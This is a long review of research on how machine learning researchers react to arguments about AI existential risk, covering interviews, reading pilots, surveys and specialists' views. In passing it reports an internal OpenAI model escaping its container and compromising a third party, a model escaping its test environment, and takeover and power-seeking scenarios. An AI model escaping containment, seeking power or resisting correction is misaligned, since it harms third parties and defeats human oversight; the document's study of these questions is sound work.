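The last three texts were Paul Christiano's *Current work in AI Alignment* (2019), Gates's June 2022 talk, and *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021) by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Christiano's text is an overview of research directions. Gates spent the first 23 minutes of the talk on the case for existential risk and the next 25 on the interviews. Schulman has a sceptic and an advocate debate arguments such as the claim that alignment problems will go away by themselves as models improve, which was also one of the interviewees' most common objections.

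### How the texts ranked

Steinhardt's posts ranked first on all three questions. The table lists each text's rank, or a range of ranks where Gates and Burns grouped several texts together.

| Text | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
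| Cotra | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Gates and Burns combined the three questions and ranked Steinhardt first, then Gates and Bowman, then Schulman and Russell. Participants tended not to like Cotra's essay, and liked Carlsmith's talk even less. Gates and Burns concluded, as they had expected, that researchers preferred technical texts that machine learning researchers had written for each other. They noted that the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were popular among effective altruists, and they themselves thought all three were great.

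Differences between neighbours in this ranking may be due to chance. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of about 0.2, on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 meant "I loved it". A reader of the pilot calculated that a gap this large would appear about 29% of the time if researchers in general liked the two equally. That calculation treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups, although the same people rated both texts. Comparing each person's two ratings could give a smaller probability, but the gap would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only if the ratings were correlated at roughly 0.7 or more.

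The difference between the top and bottom readings is easier to believe, since Steinhardt came first and Carlsmith last or joint last on all three questions. But the three results are not independent, because a person who enjoys a text will probably rate it highly on everything.

Two texts did better on some of the three questions than on others. Gates's talk did better on liking and informativeness than on agreement, where it was level with three other texts. Half of the talk reports what other researchers think, which a viewer can find interesting without being persuaded. Cotra's essay did worse than Schulman's and Russell's pieces on liking and agreement but was about as informative, so readers seem to have learned from it but still doubted it.

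Everyone read Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano in a row, starting about an hour in, and these were the three lowest-ranked texts. Tiredness can't fully explain this, because Gates's talk came next, was the longest item and did well. The order could also have affected responses in other ways. One reader suggested that someone who first meets the subject through Carlsmith may respond differently to his talk, and to everything after it, than someone who reaches him last. Gates and Burns could have tested this by shuffling the order.

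Participants may also have wanted to please Gates, whose name appeared throughout the survey and who had not yet paid them. Gates doubted that this changed the results much, since people seemed willing to criticise the texts in their written comments, and the comments on Gates's talk were no gentler than the rest. This bias would favour only the talk, one of eight texts. A wish to seem open to AI safety in general would raise all the scores without changing the ranking.

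### Philosophy, fear and missing evidence

In their written answers, participants often said they disliked philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk, or an emphasis on fears. They wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they asked for empirical evidence and for texts that were "realistic" rather than "speculative".

These objections may be more about evidence than style. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on why people disagree about the danger, thought that many machine learning researchers doubt that abstract theoretical arguments can support strong conclusions when there is little directly relevant data. If so, somebody who calls Carlsmith's talk "philosophical" is objecting to the kind of evidence he offers. Adding equations and calming the tone would not help much, but an experiment in which a real system resisted correction might.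 This explanation fits the interviewees who wanted to see examples in current systems before they took an interest.

Another reader of the pilot suspected that status was behind most of the complaints, since people may call an argument speculative when it comes from a stranger but find it deep when it comes from somebody they respect. Participants in the pilot had seen the real authors' names. The reader proposed repeating the study with the names swapped, so that Cotra's essay appeared to be by a famous machine learning researcher. Gates agreed that status seemed important but did not expect to have the money, time or access to researchers to run the test.

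Status would predict much of the ranking. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell were all established AI researchers, while Cotra and Carlsmith worked for a foundation. But Gates, whose doctorate was in cognitive science, did better than status would suggest. Christiano did worse, even though he had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. Perhaps listening to so many of the participants' colleagues gave Gates some standing. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suspected that an interviewer has to be "in-group" to some extent to have these conversations, but thought that a colleague, or a student in the same department, might qualify.

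The texts also differed in length, format, date, subject and how bluntly they discussed extinction. Eight texts are too few to separate the effect of the author from the effect of the content. The pilot is decent evidence about which of the eight to send to a researcher willing to read one, but poor evidence about why that text works.

### Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

Hobbhahn counted brief chats, group meetings and invited talks as conversations. He spoke mostly to PhD students, along with bachelor's and master's students, some postdocs and a handful of professors. He and a colleague, Nikos Bosse, took a poster titled "AI safety introduction – questions welcome" to two meetings of about 150 and 200 doctoral students in machine learning. People who stopped at the poster had already shown some curiosity, which may partly explain why he found academics more open to the subject than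 he expected. He did not record answers systematically, so his findings are impressions, though they draw on more conversations than Gates had.

Hobbhahn found that people took him less seriously when he introduced the subject with existential risk. They tended to think he was trying a Pascal's mugging on them or posturing. He thought this was understandable, since he is also sceptical when people tell him that nuclear power plants or the overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation, mostly because he can't think of a detailed way for it to happen. Academics who had never heard how AI might cause extinction also had no detailed scenario in mind.

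They were more interested when he began with a technical problem. For example, machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and it is hard to see what goes on inside them. Both problems become more worrying as the systems become more powerful. He might also point out how good GPT-3 already was and ask what could go wrong with a similar system ten years later if nobody understood or could control it. That was usually enough for them to agree that somebody should work on the problem.

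A commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's own poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, and asked whether that counted as alarmism. Hobbhahn answered that many of his conversations eventually got to existential risk, but that starting there didn't convince people. He also distinguished between saying that there are plausible arguments for extinction about which experts are highly uncertain, and saying "We're all gonna die". His advice therefore covers both when to mention the risk and how confidently to state it, and he did not test these separately.

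Gates's script also built up to the risk gradually, so a blunter opening might have produced lower acceptance rates in the interviews.

Most of the people Hobbhahn talked to thought that deliberate misuse was a much bigger problem than accidents. They found it plausible that a country would build a surveillance state with AI, but the arguments about badly specified goals were new to them and sounded strange. After some discussion, they usually agreed that unintended harm was less far-fetched than they had thought. Some also assumed that AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Hobbhahn blamed the AI safety community for explaining itself badly, and said the confusion was quick to clear up in person.

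Hobbhahn found that postdocs and professors dismissed the subject more quickly than students did. He suggested that this was because their status depended on their existing field, they saw him as a junior, and they had lived through enough hype to distrust promises of powerful AI. He cautioned that he had spoken to only a few of them, and that some seemed intrigued. Gates's interviews also give this pattern little support, since age made hardly any difference to who accepted the arguments. Professors may have been less willing to hear the case from Hobbhahn, a PhD student, than from Gates, a Stanford postdoc who was paying for their time.

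Another commenter asked Hobbhahn which senior academics had taken him seriously. He said it depended strongly on whether they thought AI would transform society soon or saw it as another hype cycle. Gates similarly found that interviewees who accepted the arguments usually expected AGI.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Hobbhahn's account and the pilot's results agree on fear and on technical content, but not on every detail. Hobbhahn wrote that detailed arguments about how deep learning could go wrong usually worked well in conversation, and named Cotra as someone who makes them. But the pilot's participants ranked Cotra's essay near the bottom. A sympathetic doctoral student who can skip what a listener already knows may be more persuasive than an essay. Hobbhahn may also have had a different piece by Cotra in mind.

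Hobbhahn also advised sending academics papers, even ones that had not been peer reviewed, because academics tended not to take blog posts seriously. Yet the participants' favourite text was a series of blog posts. A machine learning professor wrote them, which helps, but the result suggests that format matters less than Hobbhahn thought, at least to people who have agreed to read whatever they are sent.

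### Interest without a change of work

Hobbhahn found that even people who agreed that AI safety was a big problem, and knew that they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. Many asked how they could help, but often they were more interested in describing their existing topic as safety research than in changing it, which he admitted having done himself. Doctoral students need publications, and they knew that other academics might regard AI safety as "not serious" or "too abstract". They most wanted to hear how to combine safety work with an academic career.

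So he offered people options close to what they already did. Someone who worked on reinforcement learning could try designing rewards or inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, and someone who worked on neural networks could try interpretability. He also stopped trying to convince people, because that aim had made nearly every conversation feel like a failure and made him less willing to listen to criticism. Explaining why some people worry about AI went better, and he thought listeners were more comfortable when he wasn't trying to persuade them.

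Hobbhahn did know of people who had started working on AI safety because of a conversation with him. In a later comment, written for a review of the post, he said that he had since talked less to academics and more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, who seemed much more receptive. Most still did not change their actions, but more than he had expected made meaningful changes or began to spread the message, though "probably still less than 1 in 10". That is somewhat below the 15% of Gates's interviewees who reported a new action at work. The two figures are hard to compare because Hobbhahn was guessing about a different group, while Gates's interviewees were reporting on themselves and could count small actions.

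He also thought that AI safety had become much easier to talk about over the years, but he couldn't say how much his pitch had contributed. He had become more senior, more academics with good reputations had taken up the subject, and systems had become capable enough for people to picture the danger. A presenter who changed openings during those years could easily have credited the new opening with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

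### Whether to begin with the risk

The advice in both accounts was to begin with technical problems that researchers already recognise. Gates and Burns wanted more short technical primers, published papers, and lists of problems that a machine learning researcher could start on immediately. Readers of the pilot argued over this proposal. Most wanted AI safety to attract more researchers but disagreed about what the ratings meant.

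Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk in the posts that participants read, and he barely mentions alignment, so several readers objected that liking the posts shows little about researchers' views on AI risk. One reader remarked that a text on an entirely different subject could have won. Researchers who complain about existential risk and speculation may be rejecting the content itself. If so, a text they like because it omits that content has not persuaded them of anything. Another reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment research exists and what the basic arguments are. Gates replied that nobody had data on this.

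This is a strong objection to using the ranking as a measure of persuasion, but it explains the whole ranking less well, because two of the texts don't fit it. Participants evidently tolerated the subject of existential risk in some forms. Gates's talk, which covers existential risk for 23 minutes, came second, and Russell's piece, which states both of the arguments from the interviews, ranked above Christiano's overview of research.

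One reader who was open to gentler introductions worried that they might attract people to topics that matter less for preventing a catastrophe. How serious this is depends on whether researchers have to think in terms of existential risk to do useful alignment work, which Gates called a crux. If they don't, Steinhardt's posts succeed when someone who likes them goes on to study how large models fail, whatever that person believes about extinction. But if useful work requires choosing problems with a far more capable and possibly deceptive system in mind, the same person may spend years on something that doesn't help. Hobbhahn has seen people relabel their existing topics, which is some reason to take the worry seriously.

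Readers disagreed most sharply about honesty. One defended uncontroversial openings because they get people thinking about a topic, after which some may become more receptive to the larger argument or even arrive at it themselves. Another found this alarming, arguing that a method chosen because it wins people over works equally well for false conclusions, so a community that selects its arguments this way loses a check on whether it is right. The first reader replied that he had not suggested saying anything untrue, and that he would be happy for people who doubt the risk to start from claims he already accepted when trying to persuade him. He added that directing people's attention to a topic leaves them freer to reject the conclusion than pushing them to accept existential risk in one leap.

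That reply is right about Hobbhahn's technical openings, but it doesn't cover every case. Someone who worries about losing control of advanced AI and opens by saying that nobody understands the inside of a neural network is giving one of the real reasons for the worry. But if the same person talked only about biased hiring programs because listeners respond well to that topic, and never mentioned extinction, the listener would have no chance to judge the argument that actually persuaded the speaker. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post similarly argued that avoiding existential risk lets people go on misunderstanding what AI safety is about. Hobbhahn repeated that he advised only against starting with it, but he had also written that he found it easier to leave existential risk out unless people asked him about it.

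Another critic thought the exercise assumed that the arguments were correct and only their framing needed work. The critic said it would be better to find out why knowledgeable researchers have different priorities. Gates referred the critic to the interviews, which had tried to do that. Gates also did not find the disagreement suspicious, arguing that a researcher with selfish goals can rationally keep working on AI even if the risk is high. This may explain why people don't change jobs, but it doesn't explain why more than half of the interviewees called an argument invalid at some point.

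No study of machine learning researchers, including a later randomised test of readings, has isolated the effect of opening with present-day failures. Steinhardt's posts are mainly about how future systems will differ from present ones. Hobbhahn's technical openings mix existing problems, such as failures on unfamiliar inputs, with problems nobody had yet seen, such as losing control of a powerful system. The closest thing to a test of the order was done with members of the general public. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, summer 2026) reported that American focus groups responded well to a message that began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then described a recent case of an AI model escaping its test environment, and ended with future catastrophe.

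A proper test would give researchers the same passages, under the same author's name, in one of two orders. A randomly chosen half would read about the circling boat before the argument about extinction, and the other half would read the argument first. Before reading and again some months later, both groups would estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

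## What surveys and a randomised reading test found

Gates argued for one side in the interviews, and a tagger later decided what each answer meant. With a questionnaire, nobody argues with the respondents, and they choose their own answers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put some of the interviewees' objections to 111 other people in this way. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

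### Nine statements from the interviews

Severin Field used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's interviews. He reworded nine of the most common ones as statements, and respondents rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. Unlike Gates, he defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

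Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from his own fellowship programme in Cambridge. The percentages he reports for respondents' jobs fit a total of 86 people, not the full sample of 111: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. The other 25 presumably stopped before that question.

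| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that people should care about | 57% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
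| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

The objections Gates heard were common in this sample too, though none had majority support. The 51% who expected drives for self-preservation is not far below the 60% of interviewees who accepted the instrumental incentives argument at some point. But Field asked about a drive that would appear "spontaneously", without mentioning danger, while Gates described an incentive and called it dangerous.

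The 77% who agreed that researchers should be concerned is the easiest figure to read too much into. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, at least 20% agreed with both statements if the same people rated both. They may think that the public worries too much about catastrophe but that somebody in the field should still worry about it. The statement about researchers' concern also doesn't mention misalignment. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and someone with that view could easily agree with the statement.

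### "Tools" and "agents"

Field noticed that respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that AIs would be tools without goals and that people could always turn them off. He called this outlook "AI as controllable tool". Respondents who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to think that researchers should be concerned, an outlook he called "AI as uncontrollable agent". Respondents who wanted AGI built soon rated the statement that people could always turn AIs off at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

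Field describes these as two distinct world views, but his evidence shows only that certain answers go together. Answers would correlate in the same way if respondents were spread evenly along one scale from relaxed to worried, with many in the middle. Some of the answers also go together almost by definition, since a tool without goals has no drive to preserve itself.

The "tool" outlook was more common among people who knew less about AI safety. Field asked how well respondents knew four of its terms, and many had at most heard of them:

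| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

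Field's abstract misleadingly gives 21% as the share of experts who had "heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Since 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The share who had heard of it is therefore at least 37%, and higher if any of the 63% had heard of it.

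Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% (about three of roughly 20 people) agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only –0.23, so each answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

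From these links, Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. That would help people who want to persuade researchers, because unfamiliarity is easy to fix, but the links have other possible explanations. As with the interviewees who had heard of alignment, the worry may have come first, and people who find the subject silly may never learn its vocabulary. The sample also included safety researchers, who both knew the terms and worried, and this strengthens the correlation even if learning the terms changed nobody's mind. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself, but this doesn't show that studying it would reduce their concern.

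There are also sceptics who know the debate well, including most of the people Trötzmüller interviewed.

### Four readings and 87 readers

In the same survey, Field tested whether information persuades people by giving it to some respondents and not to others. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and then rated the statements again.

One passage came from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the Russell essay that Gates and Burns also used in their pilot. Another came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which warns mainly about technologies other than AI. The third came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and described a vivid near-future scenario. The control group read a *WIRED* article by Will Knight about a method for blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned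 neither AGI nor existential risk.

Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The four passages had similar effects, although readers found Russell's the most plausible and convincing. Some readers objected to the kind of evidence offered, as pilot participants had. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others disliked forecasts that simply extended a trend line.

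Field takes the small changes as support for the idea that people hold robust world views that resist new arguments. His test was far too small to support that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. A comparison of two groups will detect a true difference 80% of the time only if the difference is at least about

2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *n* is the number of people in each group. Answers to Field's statements had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so comparing the groups' answers after reading could reliably detect a difference of about 1.0 points. That is a quarter of the distance between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree".

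Comparing how much each person's answer changed is more sensitive, because most people give similar answers both times. If the answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes would be about 0.76, and the smallest detectable difference would fall to about 0.64 points. To produce a difference that large, the reading would still have to move roughly two readers in three by a whole point. Combining the three warnings and comparing them with the control would lower the detectable difference only to about half a point.

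Five minutes of reading is unlikely to have such a large effect. A more realistic effect might be 0.2 points, equivalent to one reader in five moving one step. To detect that, Field would have needed about 225 people for each passage, or 900 in all. His result is good evidence that none of the passages greatly changed opinion right away, but it doesn't show whether any of them had a modest effect, or whether Russell persuades researchers better than Aschenbrenner does.

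The study also had problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. Field told all the groups that they would read a passage about AI safety, so even the control group may have guessed what he hoped to see. Twenty-four people left before the last part of the survey, and if one passage led more sceptics to leave than another, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The passages also differ in author, subject, date and tone, so even if one had clearly been the most persuasive, the study would not have shown which of those differences mattered.

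### Russell's argument in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed much larger samples of authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

The 2022 survey is the closest match to Gates's interviews. AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, nearly the same population Gates had recruited from, and 738 replied between June and August. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts added four more venues and received 2,778 replies.

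Some respondents read a summary of Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 41% of those asked in 2023 thought the argument pointed at a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. The combined 54% is close to the 58% of interviewees who called the alignment problem argument valid, which is some reassurance that Gates's manner did not produce most of the agreement.

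The two figures measure different things, though. Interviewees could both accept and reject the argument, while survey respondents had to choose one answer. Someone can also call the problem important because wrong objectives already cause trouble in ordinary systems, without believing that such objectives will be dangerous in highly intelligent ones.

Respondents also came to see the problem as harder. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 33% of respondents to the 2016 survey rated it as harder than other problems in the field. By 2023 the share was 57%. In 2016, 63% thought that working on it was less valuable than working on other problems, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. Respondents in 2023 still did not generally think it was more valuable. Many of Gates's interviewees likewise accepted the argument but declined to work on the problem.

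The survey offers better evidence than the interviews that researchers doubt one of the two arguments more than the other. In 2023 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, as the boat did when it circled for points. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. The comparison is rough because an unexpected solution can be harmless, and an AI that merely avoids being switched off might not count as seeking power. Still, it fits Gates's early impression that researchers resisted the second argument more.

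### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023 many prominent researchers also signed public warnings about AI.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that AI can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
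| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Respondents in 2023 expected human-level AI much sooner than those in 2022, but they were no more concerned. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The change in venues surveyed probably doesn't explain this, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held very similar opinions to the rest.

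In the interviews, people who expected AGI were more likely to accept the arguments. But the surveys suggest we can't safely infer from this that researchers will become more worried as AGI seems closer. The same events that made human-level AI look closer may also have made it look more familiar or easier to control.

The dates also help to explain the distant forecasts in the interviews. In 2022, survey respondents expected AI to be able to do every occupation about a century later than every task, though the two sound like nearly the same achievement. Gates's description of AGI, which was about replacing human jobs, is closer to doing every occupation, which the survey dated to 2164. That date falls within the range of 50 to 200 years that interviewees gave most often.

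Answers about extinction also depended on wording. In 2023 one group gave a median of 5% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Another group gave 10% for the chance that this happens because people are unable to control AI. The second outcome is a case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The two medians came from different randomly assigned groups, so they don't show that any one person gave inconsistent answers. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and her colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The 5% median is therefore better evidence that many researchers do not dismiss the risk than that they have a reliable estimate of it.

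Many researchers took the possibility seriously but still distrusted other people's fears. In 2023, 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were to a large extent or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Gates's interviewees had made the same complaint about the public and films.

### Who answered, and how groups differed

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey, compared with fewer than 5% for Gates. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and offered $50. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few sceptics can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction, so the overall median doesn't depend on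 people with a strong interest in the subject.

People who had thought a lot about those effects gave a median of 9%. The difference looks much bigger in one table of the 2023 results, where 71% of them put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of people who had thought little. Another table gives a median of 5% for those who had thought a lot, on what appears to be the same question. The two tables can't both be right, because a median of 5% means that at least half the group gave 5% or less. The smaller gap is safer to use, but like Field's correlations, it doesn't show whether the thinking or the worry came first.

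Most other differences between groups were small or inconsistent. Academics and industry researchers had the same median estimate for extinction in 2023, and in the interviews their acceptance of the arguments hardly differed. In the 2022 data, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that academics were more worried on one extinction question and industry researchers were more worried on another.

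Region doesn't predict respondents' views any more reliably. In 2022 people with first degrees from North America gave higher probabilities of human-level AI turning out badly than people from Europe or Asia. In 2023 respondents from Asia gave the highest median probability of extinction, at 10% compared with 5% for the other two regions. Differences between the questions may explain the reversal, but such inconsistency in samples of hundreds or thousands is another reason to distrust the interviews' comparisons between fields.

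### Support for "AI safety" in 2019

Support for safety research rose before the interviews. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey, and 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The share was 47% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and 70% in 2023.

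Some of the rise from 2016 to 2019 may come from a change of definition. In 2016 the examples of safety research included work on long-term existential risks. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and her colleagues instead described safety research as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers oppose. But AI Impacts kept nearly the same definition from 2016 to 2023, and support still rose by more than 20 percentage points, so the new wording cannot explain the longer trend.

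Only 3% of respondents in 2019 had never heard of AI safety, and 15% said they were very familiar with it, an answer meant for people who had worked on the topic. By comparison, three of Gates's 97 interviewees already did alignment research. Because the definition of AI safety was broad, many of the 15% were probably thinking of what Gates called near-term safety.

When Zhang and colleagues asked which problems companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years, researchers gave high ratings to bias in criminal justice, safe self-driving cars and mass surveillance. They rated the alignment of AI with human values as less important than the American public did. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers the forecasting part of the same survey, found respondents optimistic about AI's effect on humanity, so researchers can want more safety research without being pessimistic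 about AI.

Researchers were more willing to say they would act against a use of AI they opposed. Of those who opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid such work if their organisation took it up, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. These answers were hypothetical, and there is reason to be cautious about them, since none of the 13 interviewees who expressed interest in alignment research later reported a new action. But in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on a military computer vision project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Those employees had a specific decision to oppose and an employer who could reverse it, while people who heard Gates's story about an AI chief executive had neither.

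### What "AGI" stands for

Researchers in the AI safety community can easily overestimate what their colleagues outside it have heard. *My hobby*, a post by the blogger nablatheta, describes stopping people at random in the conference hall at NeurIPS in December 2024 and asking what "AGI" stands for. Of the 38 who answered, 24 (63%) knew. Others guessed "artificial generative intelligence" or "Amazon general intelligence".

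The sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 47% to 77%, and it includes only people who happened to walk past and agreed to talk. Some people may also know the idea but not the English abbreviation. nablatheta repeated the poll with 115 people at the December 2025 conference, which Alex Reisner covered for *The Atlantic*. According to Landymore in *Fear and Loathing*, Reisner heard many people there speak of AI in grand terms. But a reporter looking for people with something to say about AGI will meet few who have never heard of it.

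Gates explained AGI before asking about it, and Field and AI Impacts wrote definitions into their questions. A recruitment email or essay that uses "AGI" without explaining it may lose some machine learning researchers before they reach the argument.

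## What interviews with safety specialists and frontier-lab researchers add

Very few of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 knew either argument in detail. People who work on AI safety or build the largest models have had longer to think about the subject. Three sets of interviews between 2023 and 2025 recorded how worried some of them were and why. Many gave reasons that don't depend on either of Gates's arguments.

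### How strong worried researchers find the evidence

In 2023 AI Impacts interviewed six researchers about the evidence for existential risk from AI. All six spent at least some of their working time on reducing that risk, according to its *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. They knew the evidence well but also had an incentive to interpret it as strong.

Even so, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) reported that most of the six thought the evidence for misaligned power-seeking was at least somewhat speculative or uncertain. Misaligned power-seeking, in which a system with the wrong goals tries to gain power in ways its designers did not intend, combines Gates's two arguments.

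Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, feared this outcome most and put the chance of AI causing extinction within 15 years at about 10%. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she attributed roughly 60% of her view to conceptual arguments and 40% to empirical examples. She thought the evidence for misspecified objectives was strong, with more than 70 recorded cases like the circling boat. She considered the evidence for power-seeking much less certain because current systems did not pursue goals consistently enough to show it.

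Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1–10%. The general argument that AI will become very powerful persuaded him most. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, he attributed only about half of the existential risk to misalignment and thought misuse and other dangers also mattered.

The most pessimistic of the three was an anonymous computer science professor who also worked on alignment at a major AI laboratory. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, the professor gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that people permanently lose control of their future. The professor expected our descendants to become alien to us even without AI, and thought AI would only speed up the change. In the long run, the professor expected either competition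 to run out of control or a totalitarian state to make its values permanent, a view that doesn't depend on either of Gates's arguments.

The professor agreed with critics that the evidence was weaker than governments usually want before adopting expensive policies. The professor was convinced anyway by their own record of well-calibrated judgments, the accomplished people who shared the belief, and the poor quality of the counterarguments. If specialists partly rely on each other's judgment, as this professor did, 20 worried specialists provide less independent evidence than 20 people who reached the same view separately.

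The findings also depend on who is interviewed. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of an AI alignment newsletter, summarises four earlier AI Impacts conversations with optimistic researchers. These researchers were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and expected the problem to become easier to solve once people knew more about powerful systems.

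In October 2023 Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power in the real world. The evidence has since become stronger. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that broke out of its container in July 2026 and compromised a third party. The instrumental incentives argument predicts this kind of behaviour, because access to more systems helps with many tasks. But one escape does not show that the model would also resist shutdown, or that it sought power for anything beyond its task.

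### Which catastrophe safety specialists expect

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*. He asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily reject it, because McLean counted only views that people brought up.

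One of the two who rejected it, Alex Turner, argued that AI systems had not turned out to be "literal genies" that misread every request. His example was that a user can ask for a small program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. Like GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours, this is better evidence that a system understands what people want than that it will always act on it. Turner did think an AI takeover was possible, but only if a person ordered it, and he was more worried about misuse than misalignment, as were some of Gates's interviewees.

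Adam Gleave defended the takeover story against people who, like several of Trötzmüller's sceptics, doubt that software could do much harm by itself. He asked them to imagine what a thousand copies of themselves could do if they worked constantly. The team behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably had no more than 100 people. This is a good reply to the claim that a system without a body is harmless, though taking over the world would require far more than causing serious damage.

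Other specialists feared slower harms. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, but gave about a 5% chance to extreme inequality that becomes permanent once most people's labour has no value. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that no longer needs people, who end up in something like a wildlife preserve. Gillian Hadfield worried that banks and courts would come to depend on AI that does not reliably follow social rules, and that people would stop trusting those institutions as a result. Four interviewees were very uncertain and doubted that any simple story would capture what happens.

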